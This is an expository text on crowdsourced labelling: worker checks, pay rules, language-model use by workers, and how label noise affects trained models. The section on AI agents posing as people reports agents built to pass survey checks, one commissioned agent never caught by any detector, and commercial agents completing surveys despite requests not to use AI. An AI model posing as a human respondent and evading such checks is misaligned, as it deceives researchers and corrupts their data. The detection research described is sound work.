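A worker's approval rate is only as reliable as the checks requesters make on the work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited people from Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, all with approval rates above 98%. On the same five-minute survey, they suspected 8% of the Prolific participants of using a language model, compared with 83.7% of those from Mechanical Turk. They paid even the participants they suspected, which protects anyone wrongly suspected. But if other requesters do the same, they will learn little from an approval rate about who uses a model.

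*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out that such checks date from a time when the main worry was inattention. Language models can often pass them, but people who use the models may still fail them. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected model users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin guess that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

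### Paying more, and paying for results

Vaughan points to several experiments on whether higher pay gets more effort from workers. In one, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009) paid Mechanical Turk workers different amounts to sort traffic-camera pictures and solve word puzzles. Those paid more did more work, but not better work. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others.

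Another approach is to pay a bonus for good answers. Chien-Ju Ho, Vaughan and colleagues (2015) found that this improved quality on some tasks, such as proofreading, where people find more mistakes if they look for longer, but not on tasks where extra effort made little difference. The bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice, but exactly how good their answers had to be to earn it mattered less. The experiments also suggested that ordinary pay already works a little like a bonus, because workers expect requesters to reject very poor work.

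Bonuses of this kind require some way of recognising a good answer, which usually means gold questions again.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction needs no gold answers because it bases each worker's pay on other workers' answers. The ESP game awarded points in a similar way, but it needed taboo words to keep players from agreeing too easily. Paying for agreement alone has the same weakness. If most comments are harmless, two workers can agree most of the time by marking every comment "not abusive".

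Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) solved this problem by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. In a simple version of their rule, Ana and Ben both label comment 1. Ana alone labels comment 2, and Ben alone labels comment 3. Each of them then earns

$$\text{payment} = \mathbf{1}[A_1 = B_1] - \mathbf{1}[A_2 = B_3]$$

where $A_1$ is Ana's answer to comment 1, and so on, and each bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. The payment can be −1, 0 or 1, so a developer would add it to a base wage or total it over many items.

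Suppose that 20% of comments are abusive and that Ben's accuracy is 0.9. He answers "no" to 74% of comments. If Ana always answers "no", she matches him on comment 1 with probability 0.74. But her "no" on comment 2 also matches his answer to comment 3 with probability 0.74, so on average she earns nothing. Random guessing earns nothing either, for the same reason.

If Ana does the work and also has an accuracy of 0.9, they agree on comment 1 with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Their answers to the two different comments match with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615. Ana therefore earns the difference, 0.205, on average. This payment is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, observed agreement minus chance agreement. It becomes very small when one label is rare. The two annotators in the earlier example, who each marked 5 of 100 comments as abusive, would earn only 0.035 on average.

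The rule assumes that:

- Ana and Ben's answers are related only through the correct answer;
- the comments are similar enough that answers to two different ones show how much agreement would occur by chance;
- neither worker knows which comments will count for which part of the payment;
- the other worker is trying. If Ben guesses at random, Ana's effort earns her nothing.

Collusion breaks the first assumption. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to answer "yes" whenever a comment has an even number of letters. They will always agree on comment 1 and match about half the time on the two different comments, so each will earn 0.5. With this mix of comments, even two workers who never made a mistake would earn only 0.32 each. Random pairing makes collusion harder, but a rule this simple could spread on a workers' forum.

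Language models can have a similar effect even when workers don't collude. If Ana and Ben both paste their comments into the same model, and it gives them the same answers with an accuracy of 0.9, they will each average 0.385. That is nearly twice what they would earn by doing equally accurate work themselves.

### Workers who use language models

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The task came from an earlier study, so they had human summaries written before ChatGPT existed. They trained a classifier to distinguish these from ChatGPT's summaries, and it was 99% accurate on examples it had not seen. They then applied it to 46 new summaries by crowd workers.

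The classifier attributed 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) to a model at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. The keystroke logs supported the lower estimate. Only five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of the 13 summaries that included pasted text but shared little wording with the original abstract, it attributed 10 to a model. However, the sample was very small, and the task was easy for ChatGPT and laborious for people.

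In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific and again estimated that about a third of workers used a model. They then divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of preventing this. Estimated use fell from 27.6% with no measures to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image, whose text they could not copy. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers given away by signs such as stray text from the ChatGPT website admitted using it.

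The summaries attributed to models were more alike but arguably better, keeping 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for those classified as human. A developer who only wants good summaries may not mind workers using models, though asking the model directly would probably be cheaper. Their use of models is a serious problem for anyone who wants to study how people summarise or needs human writing to compare with a model's.

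Two years later, Xu and Malkin surveyed people about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every written question, or who said they had used a model. A single paste proves little, because nearly a third of their participants had copied or pasted something at least once. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% did so on a page with a written question.

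Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 participants suspected of using a model named a scientist (six chose Alan Turing), compared with one of the other 153. Their written answers about data policy were also longer and more similar to each other in meaning. The suspects did not work faster, so looking for unusually quick work would not have caught them. Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm who had used a model, but 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did.

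Disabling copy and paste in the Mechanical Turk survey did not ensure that participants wrote their own answers or made an effort. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

### AI agents posing as people

An AI agent can complete an entire task by itself, whereas a person using a chatbot still has to open the task. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that gave coherent answers throughout a survey and passed checks meant to catch inattentive people and machines. The study showed what an agent could do, but not how many agents were on real platforms.

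Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested 12 checks on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents. They kept the five that caught agents while rarely failing people. The best one looked at typing, including unnatural speed or rhythm and suspicious pasting. The others were two hidden instructions that only a program would read, a question designed to expose more knowledge than a person would have, and a later version of reCAPTCHA. They then ran the survey on seven platforms.

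| Source of participants | Failed the typing check | Failed at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) found far fewer agents. It covered 5,200 people on ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The detected responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models, because their quality was poor, whereas real language-model agents that the researchers ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

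Prolific funded that study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood objected that outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not released its detection tool. Gordon in effect replied with the tool's test results, in which it caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

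The two studies' results probably differ partly because they counted different things. A person who looks up an answer or pastes text from a chatbot could fail one of Zhang and colleagues' checks, while the Prolific tool checked only for agents. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often confuse these cases. They add that completing one survey is much easier for an agent than keeping a convincing account on a platform that tracks its members' identities and behaviour over time. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal they sent the reply to rejected it. Mechanical Turk was by far the worst in both studies, and the failure rate on Prolific was not clearly different from that of people tested in person.

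Detection may get harder. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that machine-text detectors easily caught simple uses of a model but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a particular person throughout a survey. Clues from the agents' behaviour improved detection. Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent from a designer who knew all their checks and could practise on the survey. The final version was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not reassured by that cost, because the price of running agents has fallen so quickly.

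Some commercial agents also refuse the work. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin asked three of them to fill in versions of the drone survey. Google's Gemini declined in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude completed 35 of 90, but none of the 30 that included a request not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of those 30, each time ticking a box to say it could not guarantee that it would avoid using AI. Telling the agents to avoid detection made Claude and Perplexity less likely to finish the ordinary version.

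Mechanical Turk, the worst source in all these comparisons, has since closed, but the reasons people had for cheating on it remain. Prolific now has more than 200,000 participants. Its chief executive describes identity checks and a refund of twice the price for any response from an AI agent in *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026). Bradley also puts the cost of a good respondent, at a strict quality threshold, at $8.26 on platforms that recruit their own participants and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' participants. Bradley has an obvious interest in that comparison, but a low price per answer is a poor guide to cost if most of the answers have to be discarded.

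### What copied answers do to the labels

Nearly all these measurements come from surveys and writing tasks. Workers who label by clicking leave no pasted text, so the same logs would be much less useful for studying labelling, where the rates could be higher or lower.

Workers who copy answers from a language model can undermine a majority vote. Suppose five workers label each item, each has a 40% chance of copying from the same model, and the model always gives the same answer to the same item. On 32% of items, at least three of the five votes will be copies, so the model's answer will become the label. Errors in the copied votes are perfectly correlated. Tchernichovski and Jacoby describe widely used agents as often nearly identical clones, and suggest that growing similarity among answers could serve as a warning even when each answer looks normal.

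Copied answers can also bias results. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the checks rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The Mechanical Turk group as a whole rated it much more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

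The effect is worse when developers use the labels to test a model. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, honest workers are right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. The model will agree with honest labels on 74% of items. If 40% of the labels are copies of the model's answers, agreement rises to 84%, although the model is no better. Now suppose a second model is right on 85% of questions, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first model or the workers. It would agree with honest labels on 78% of items but with the partly copied labels on only 75%, so a developer using the partly copied labels to choose between the two would pick the worse model.

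## What wrong labels do to a trained model

Some of the final labels will be wrong however a developer collects and combines answers. Premise 4 is that these errors do little harm, or that someone can correct them. The harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones. A model can learn the right answers when 40% of its labels are wrong, but it can also learn a false rule when only 3% are.

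### Three kinds of noise

Suppose that every comment is either abusive or harmless. What matters is what the chance of a wrong label depends on.

- Uniform noise: every label has the same probability *e* of being wrong, whatever the comment. If each label comes from one worker with accuracy *p*, whose slips have nothing to do with the comment, then *e* = 1 − *p*.
- Class-dependent noise: the probability is *e*₊ for comments that are really abusive and *e*₋ for harmless ones. Workers who skim might miss 40% of the abusive comments but wrongly flag only 5% of the harmless ones. Dawid and Skene's confusion matrices describe workers in this way.
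- Example-dependent noise: the probability *e*(*x*) varies with the comment *x* itself. Workers may mislabel sarcasm more often than plain insults.

The first two are random label noise, because among comments of the same class the errors don't depend on content. Example-dependent noise can amount to systematic label error, especially where *e*(*x*) is above one half. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that labels from a previously trained model may be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the data. Workers who paste in a language model's answers could bring the same problem into a human-labelled dataset.

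### The price of random errors

Let π be the probability that a comment is abusive, judging by its text. Under uniform noise it gets the label "abusive" if it is abusive and the label is right, or if it is harmless and the label is wrong. The probability of that label is

$$\tilde{\pi} = (1-e)\,\pi + e\,(1-\pi) = (1-2e)\,\pi + e$$

With *e* = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, and 0.3 becomes 0.38. But 0.5 stays the same for any *e*, because (1 − 2*e*)/2 + *e* = 0.5. So as long as *e* is below 0.5, every comment stays on the same side of 0.5, and the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. Its probabilities will be too cautious, though, since with 20% noise they can't go below 0.2 or above 0.8.

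The same algebra applies to whole classifiers. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, a classifier that is wrong on a share *R* of comments will disagree with the labels on a share *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*R*. With 20% of the labels wrong, two classifiers that are wrong on 5% and 15% of comments will disagree with the labels on 23% and 29%. The better classifier still leads, but by 6 percentage points instead of 10.

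That smaller lead is why noise costs data. The result goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, who considered a learner choosing among *N* candidate rules, one of them correct. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. As Diochnos states the theorem, the chosen rule will have an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples *m* satisfies

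$$m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2e)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

A rule with error rate ε disagrees with the noisy labels only ε(1 − 2*e*) more often than the correct rule does. The number of examples needed to detect this difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so for a given ε it is proportional to 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

| Wrong labels | Examples needed, relative to the same formula at *e* = 0 |
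|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

These are worst-case guarantees, so a real project may need far fewer examples. They also understate how much more data slightly noisy labels require than perfect ones, because a single mismatch with a perfect label is enough to eliminate a rule. The guarantees cover the number of examples but not the computing time. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for some very simple kinds of rule, which means no known fast method always works.

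### Correcting for lopsided errors

Class-dependent noise moves the line. The probability of the label "abusive" is now

$$\tilde{\pi} = (1-e_+-e_-)\,\pi + e_-$$

The skimming workers above miss 40% of abusive comments and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, so the probability that they label a comment abusive reaches one half only when π is 0.82. A model trained on their labels will let a comment pass even if it is 80% likely to be abusive, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

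A developer who knows the two rates can fix it. Training penalises a model for its mistakes, and the penalty, or loss, ℓ(*t*, *y*) depends on the model's output *t* and the label *y*. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, looked for a replacement loss that would equal the true one on average, even though the model sees only noisy labels. That gives one equation for truly abusive comments (+) and one for harmless ones (−):

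$$(1-e_+)\,\tilde{\ell}(t,+) + e_+\,\tilde{\ell}(t,-) = \ell(t,+)$$

$$(1-e_-)\,\tilde{\ell}(t,-) + e_-\,\tilde{\ell}(t,+) = \ell(t,-)$$

Solving them gives the corrected loss:

$$\tilde{\ell}(t,+) = \frac{(1-e_-)\,\ell(t,+) - e_+\,\ell(t,-)}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad \tilde{\ell}(t,-) = \frac{(1-e_+)\,\ell(t,-) - e_-\,\ell(t,+)}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

We can check the first equation by substituting both solutions into its left-hand side. The terms in ℓ(*t*, −) cancel, and the coefficient of ℓ(*t*, +) in the numerator is (1 − *e*₊)(1 − *e*₋) − *e*₊*e*₋ = 1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋, which cancels the denominator.

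To check this with numbers, suppose 40% of abusive comments are labeled harmless and 5% of harmless comments are labeled abusive. The penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. If the model calls a comment harmless, the corrected penalty is 0.95 / 0.55 = 1.73 when the label is "abusive" and −0.05 / 0.55 = −0.09 when it is "harmless". The average penalty is then 0.6 × 1.73 − 0.4 × 0.09, or 1, for an abusive comment and 0.05 × 1.73 − 0.95 × 0.09, or 0, for a harmless one. These averages are right, but the correction makes individual penalties vary more, so the model needs more examples to average them out.

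Natarajan and colleagues also found a simpler remedy, weighting mistakes on the two labels differently. This amounts to flagging a comment when the probability of the label "abusive" exceeds (1 − *e*₊ + *e*₋)/2, which is 32.5% for the skimming workers.

The threshold depends only on the difference between the two rates. A developer who wrongly assumes 20% for both classes gets a threshold of 50%, so the correction does nothing. One who swaps the rates gets 67.5%, and the model will never flag anything, because workers label even the most blatant abuse correctly only 60% of the time.

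Natarajan and colleagues tested wrong guesses of the error rates on six small datasets, with the guesses off by between 0.1 and 0.4. Accuracy fell as the guesses got worse, though mostly not by much. But both classes had the same true error rate in that test, so it gives little evidence about what happens when a developer has not noticed that workers miss one class much more often than the other.

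In practice the rates are hard to get. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this as the bottleneck for nearly all such methods, which need clean labels, repeated labels or extra assumptions to estimate them. Uniform noise is the easiest case. A perfect rule disagrees with the labels at exactly the rate *e*, so the lowest disagreement rate that any rule achieves is an estimate of *e*. (A developer has to measure it on examples not used in training, because a large network can memorise its training labels and disagree with none of them.)

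If the noise can be corrected, cheap noisy labels may be a better buy than expensive clean ones. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) shows that the guaranteed error still shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, but with a larger constant. It suggests multiplying the price of each kind of data by the square of the largest value its corrected loss can take, and buying the kind with the lowest result first. With 20% uniform noise and a penalty of 1 for a mistake, that value is 1.33, so a noisy label is worth up to 56% of the price of a clean one. The rule is only a rough guide, because the figure drops to 36% if the penalty is +½ for a mistake and −½ for a correct answer, even though this change doesn't affect which model is best.

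### Errors that more data makes worse

All these remedies assume that errors within a class do not depend on an example's content. Suppose instead that 5% of comments are abusive jokes, the instructions do not mention jokes, and workers label 60% of these jokes harmless. Every other label is right, so only 3% of all labels are wrong. If those errors were uniform noise, the developer would need about 13% more data to compensate.

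A model that gets every comment right will match 97% of these labels, but a model that calls every joke harmless will match 98%. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favours the second model, which is wrong on one comment in twenty.

More data makes the model more likely to learn the wrong answer about jokes. If it treats all jokes alike, it in effect takes a majority vote over their labels, each of which has a 40% chance of being right. With 20 comments, about one of them a joke, the model has a 40% chance of learning the right answer. With 220 comments and 11 jokes, the chance falls to 25%, the same as for a majority vote of 11 workers with an accuracy of 0.4. With 2,020 comments and 101 jokes, it falls to about 2%.

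Angluin and Laird gave a similar small example. All the items are positive, but they come in two kinds. The first makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time, and the second makes up 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that calls the first kind negative disagrees with only 47.2%. The false rule fits better even though the average noise rate is below one half. The rate needs to be below one half for each kind of item. The right answer is then the more common label everywhere, and a flexible enough model can find it with enough data.

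A vote among several workers does not help with the jokes either, because most workers mislabel them. It does remove many random errors elsewhere, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be systematic.

Diochnos distinguishes an adversary who gets to change labels at random moments from one who can choose which examples to corrupt. Given enough data, a learner can tolerate the random kind at any rate below one half, but an adversary who chooses the examples can do serious damage with few changes. If a group makes up 5% of the data, flipping just over half of its labels, or about 2.5% of the total, can be enough to make a model wrong on that group.

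### Neural networks and random labels

The guarantee for choosing among *N* rules is of little use for a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million rules. For an error rate of 10%, the formula would require more than four billion examples, even without noise. Networks of that size can fit their training data perfectly, including the wrong labels, and many researchers expected this memorisation to ruin performance on new data.

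Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that neural networks often remain accurate when trained on many wrong labels. They added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every correct one. Because some random labels are right by chance, 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A small network trained on this mixture read 91% of new digits correctly. With ten random labels for each correct one, a larger network got 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories.

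With ten categories, random errors are spread over nine wrong answers, so the right answer can still be the most common label when most labels are wrong. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with *K* classes and uniform noise below (*K* − 1)/*K*, certain networks approach the best possible classifier as the training data grows without limit, even with no correction for the noise. For ten classes that threshold is 90%, just above the 89% of labels that were wrong in the most diluted digit data.

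Here too, wrong labels greatly increased the number of examples needed. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 examples to 510,000, or 23 times as many. The right answer's lead over any single wrong one fell from 1 in 11 labels to 1 in 51. The old inverse-square law predicts that this drop would require 21.5 times as many examples, which is a good estimate even for a network.

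Their explanation is that training averages over batches of examples. The effects of random labels push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while those of correct labels push it the same way. Larger batches helped, which fits this explanation.

They also tried noise that favoured particular wrong answers. Networks still worked as long as the correct label remained the most common by at least a small margin, and failed when a wrong one became about as common. In all these experiments, though, the errors depended at most on an image's category, not on the image itself. The number of correct labels also stayed fixed as the noise grew, whereas a developer with a fixed budget gets fewer correct labels when workers make more mistakes.

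### What real workers' errors do: CIFAR-10N

Most experiments on noisy labels used simulated errors, because researchers usually had no correct labels against which to check real ones. To collect real errors that could be checked, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, created CIFAR-10N by having Mechanical Turk workers relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each image, for a base payment of three cents per ten images, or $450 in total before bonuses. The researchers rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, and did not use the correct labels to screen anyone.

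Individual labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of three workers was wrong on 9% of images. If the errors had been independent and evenly spread over the nine wrong categories, the vote would have been wrong on only about 6%. The published figures also imply that all three workers chose the same wrong category for roughly 240 images, compared with about three if errors had been independent and evenly spread. This is partly because some categories look alike in a picture 32 pixels wide, and workers often confused trucks with cars.

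The workers' errors were also example-dependent, meaning that they varied with the image and not just its category. Wei and colleagues sorted the images in each category into five groups, using a neural network to measure similarity, and found that workers made different mistakes in different groups. A statistical test showed that these differences were unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers then trained the same network on the workers' labels and on simulated labels with the same error rates between each pair of categories. They included a deliberately bad set that used a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one.

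| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy with workers' errors | Accuracy with simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 labels | 0% | 92.9% | – |
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Worst of three | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The network lost less than one point of accuracy with simulated errors at the 9% rate, but five points with the workers' own errors. Testing premise 4 only on simulated noise would have given a far too optimistic result.

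Earlier experiments with simulated noise suggested that networks learn the correctly labelled examples first and memorise the wrong labels later, so stopping training early gives some protection. Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorised workers' errors more readily than simulated ones. They attribute this to people mislabelling mainly the misleading or ambiguous images, such as a truck that looks like a car, which a network can easily learn as a car.

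Correcting the loss with the error rates between categories, much as Natarajan and colleagues proposed, raised accuracy on the worst set only from 77.7% to 79.8%. A small gain is expected if the errors depend on more than the category. Divide-Mix, which picks out labels likely to be clean and uses the remaining images differently, reached 92.6% and did almost as well with workers' errors as with simulated ones. Some of that improvement does not come from handling noise, because Divide-Mix also trains two networks and alters the images in more ways. It scored higher on the original labels too (95.4%).

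Real errors were not always harder to handle than simulated ones. On a companion dataset with 100 categories, where 40% of workers' labels were wrong, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 76.7% to 55.5%, but simulated errors were nearly as damaging, and several methods did slightly better with the real ones. Some of the "errors" were reasonable answers, since workers tended to write "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label was "flatfish".

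### Tuning a method on noisy labels

The newer methods have settings, such as how long to train or how heavily to discount a suspect label, and the best values differ between datasets. Developers normally choose these values by comparing results on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. If crowd workers also labelled the validation data, their errors make the comparison noisy.

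Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) argue in *crowd-hpo* that researchers had mostly avoided the problem of choosing a method's settings without correct labels. Earlier comparisons of methods for learning from crowds either used default settings or tuned them on validation data with correct labels, which developers who rely on a crowd usually lack. On a set of news articles, the method that did best with default settings came fifth after tuning on correct labels, while the ninth-place method came first. Rankings of these methods in older papers therefore deserve some caution.

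Under uniform noise, tuning on noisy validation labels should work in principle, since the better model still agrees with more of them, but the noise shrinks its measured lead. Suppose two settings give true accuracies of 90% and 92%, and 20% of the validation labels are wrong. The measured accuracies will average 74.0% and 75.2%. With 1,000 validation examples, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the worse setting will often appear better.

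Herde and colleagues compared several ways of choosing settings from crowd labels alone. Some of these combine workers' answers or give certain examples more weight. They ran 13 methods on 35 datasets with labels from real workers, and concluded that choosing settings this way is effective.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with because the validation labels can contain the same mistakes as the training labels. In the example of the abusive jokes, validation would also favour the model that lets them pass, by 98% to 97%. Herde and colleagues describe a partial remedy from a 2017 study by Inouye and others. It adds simulated errors to the training labels but not to the validation labels. This penalises settings that make a model pick up false patterns too easily. The method did better than ordinary validation, but it requires an estimate of what the workers' errors look like.

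## One label for many examples, or several labels for fewer

A developer can reduce random labeling errors by collecting several labels for each example and taking a vote, or can collect so many examples that the errors average out. With a fixed budget, the developer can spend the next payment on either another label for an example that already has one or a first label for a new example.

New examples are not always free. A photograph from the web costs almost nothing, but if the task is to decide whether two web pages describe the same product, someone has to extract the details from both pages before a worker can label the pair. Sheng and colleagues therefore gave the example and the label separate prices. With *n* examples and *k* labels for each, the cost is

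$$B = n\,(C_U + k\,C_L)$$

where $C_U$ is the price of an unlabelled example and $C_L$ the price of a label.

Suppose the budget is $1,200, a label costs 10 cents and workers are 70% accurate. An example whose majority label has accuracy *q* is worth (2*q* − 1)² of a correctly labelled one, by the inverse-square law for noisy labels. The table compares the case where examples are free with the case where they cost 30 cents each.

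| Labels per example | Accuracy of the majority label | Free examples: number, and what they are worth | 30-cent examples: number, and what they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 12,000, worth 1,920 | 3,000, worth 480 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 4,000, worth 1,290 | 2,000, worth 645 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 2,400, worth 1,090 | 1,500, worth 681 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 1,714, worth 959 | 1,200, worth 671 |

One label per example works best by a wide margin when examples are free, and worst when an example costs three times as much as a label. With these workers, three labels per example become better than one once an example costs about as much as a label. With workers who are 90% accurate, an example has to cost about four times as much as a label before three labels are better.

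Experiments have found cases where a majority vote is worth buying even when examples are free, although this arithmetic implies that it never is. The arithmetic fails in these cases because the inverse-square law assumes a learner that averages over its labels, and some learners do little averaging.

### Relabelling everything

Sheng and colleagues took 12 datasets with correct labels, replaced some labels at random with wrong ones, trained decision trees on the result, and tested the trees on correctly labeled examples. A decision tree classifies an example by checking a series of features, such as whether a mushroom has a certain smell.

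On the mushroom data, with 100 initial examples and workers who were right with probability *p* = 0.6, buying more labels for those examples improved the tree more than spending the same money on labels for new ones, even though the new examples themselves were free. With 50 initial examples and *p* = 0.8, labeling new examples helped more, because a few extra votes made the original 50 labels nearly perfect and further votes could add little.

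They then priced an example at three times as much as a label and bought five labels for each example. At *p* = 0.6 this beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The advantage tended to grow as they spent more. With better workers (*p* = 0.8), relabelling still became more attractive as examples got more expensive.

Sheng and colleagues also tried training on both labels when workers disagreed, weighted to preserve the uncertainty, instead of only the majority label. At *p* = 0.6 this did at least as well as majority voting and usually better, but at *p* = 0.8 it made no difference.

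### Relabelling only the doubtful items

Buying five labels for every item wastes money, since some items need only one. But Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling the items with the most evenly split votes did worse in the long run than treating all items alike. If each labeler is right 60% of the time (*p* = 0.6), an item with 600 votes for "yes" and 400 for "no" has a practically certain answer, yet this method keeps relabeling it because the votes are split. Meanwhile, an item with three matching votes gets no more labels, even though those votes are wrong 23% of the time when the two answers are equally common.

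Their better score is the probability that more votes would overturn the current majority. The calculation starts by assuming that every possible long-run share of "yes" votes is equally likely, then updates on the votes so far. The probability that the long-run majority differs from the current one is 31% after a vote of 2 to 1, 6% after 3 to 0, and practically zero after 600 to 400.

The researchers computed a second score from the model by training ten trees on the current labels and looking for items where the trees' average prediction was close to 50%. They also combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so an item gets low priority if either score indicates little uncertainty about its label.

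Every item began with three labels, and each method then chose where to spend the rest. These are the average accuracies across the 12 datasets at *p* = 0.6:

| How the next labels were assigned | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Equally to all items | 73.65% |
| By doubt about the votes | 76.35% |
| By the model's doubt | 78.77% |
| By both | 79.46% |

The combined score beat equal treatment on every dataset. The model's doubt alone did slightly worse than equal treatment on two.

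Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, studied why a model's uncertainty helps in choosing which examples to relabel. A wrong label makes the examples around it harder to fit, so a model trained on the noisy data is often uncertain where the labels are wrong. On the mushroom data, such a model was much better at selecting examples to relabel than one trained on perfect labels, which kept selecting the same few hard examples regardless of the labels workers had given.

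Later work supports collecting more labels for some examples than for others. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) estimated each labeller's accuracy and a confidence for each label, which let the same simulated budget cover about 50% more images in one setting and 23% more in another. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) used real crowd labels for news articles and found that methods that collected labels from several workers for a chosen item tended to beat methods that used only the highest-rated worker.

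### Rigid and flexible learners

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, got a less encouraging result. They also used 12 datasets, mostly different ones, with free examples and simulated workers at *p* = 0.55. Relabelling helped on only 5 of them, even though they saved some labels by no longer asking about an item as soon as one answer had enough votes to win.

Their model was logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single straight boundary. To explain why this matters, they give the example of a model that has to learn who is a senior citizen, where the right answer is everyone over 65. A rigid learner can choose only one cut-off age. If a worker has labelled a 30-year-old as a senior citizen, no sensible cut-off fits that label, so the learner ignores it. New examples help because some of them will be people close to 65, who show more exactly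 where the cut-off is.

A flexible learner can divide the ages into any number of ranges, including a small one around 30 that fits the mistake. An extreme case is a learner that copies the label of the most similar person in its training data. It never averages labels across examples, so with single labels from workers who are 75% accurate, it will be right about 75% of the time however many examples it has. Labeling each example by a majority vote of three workers raises this to about 84%.

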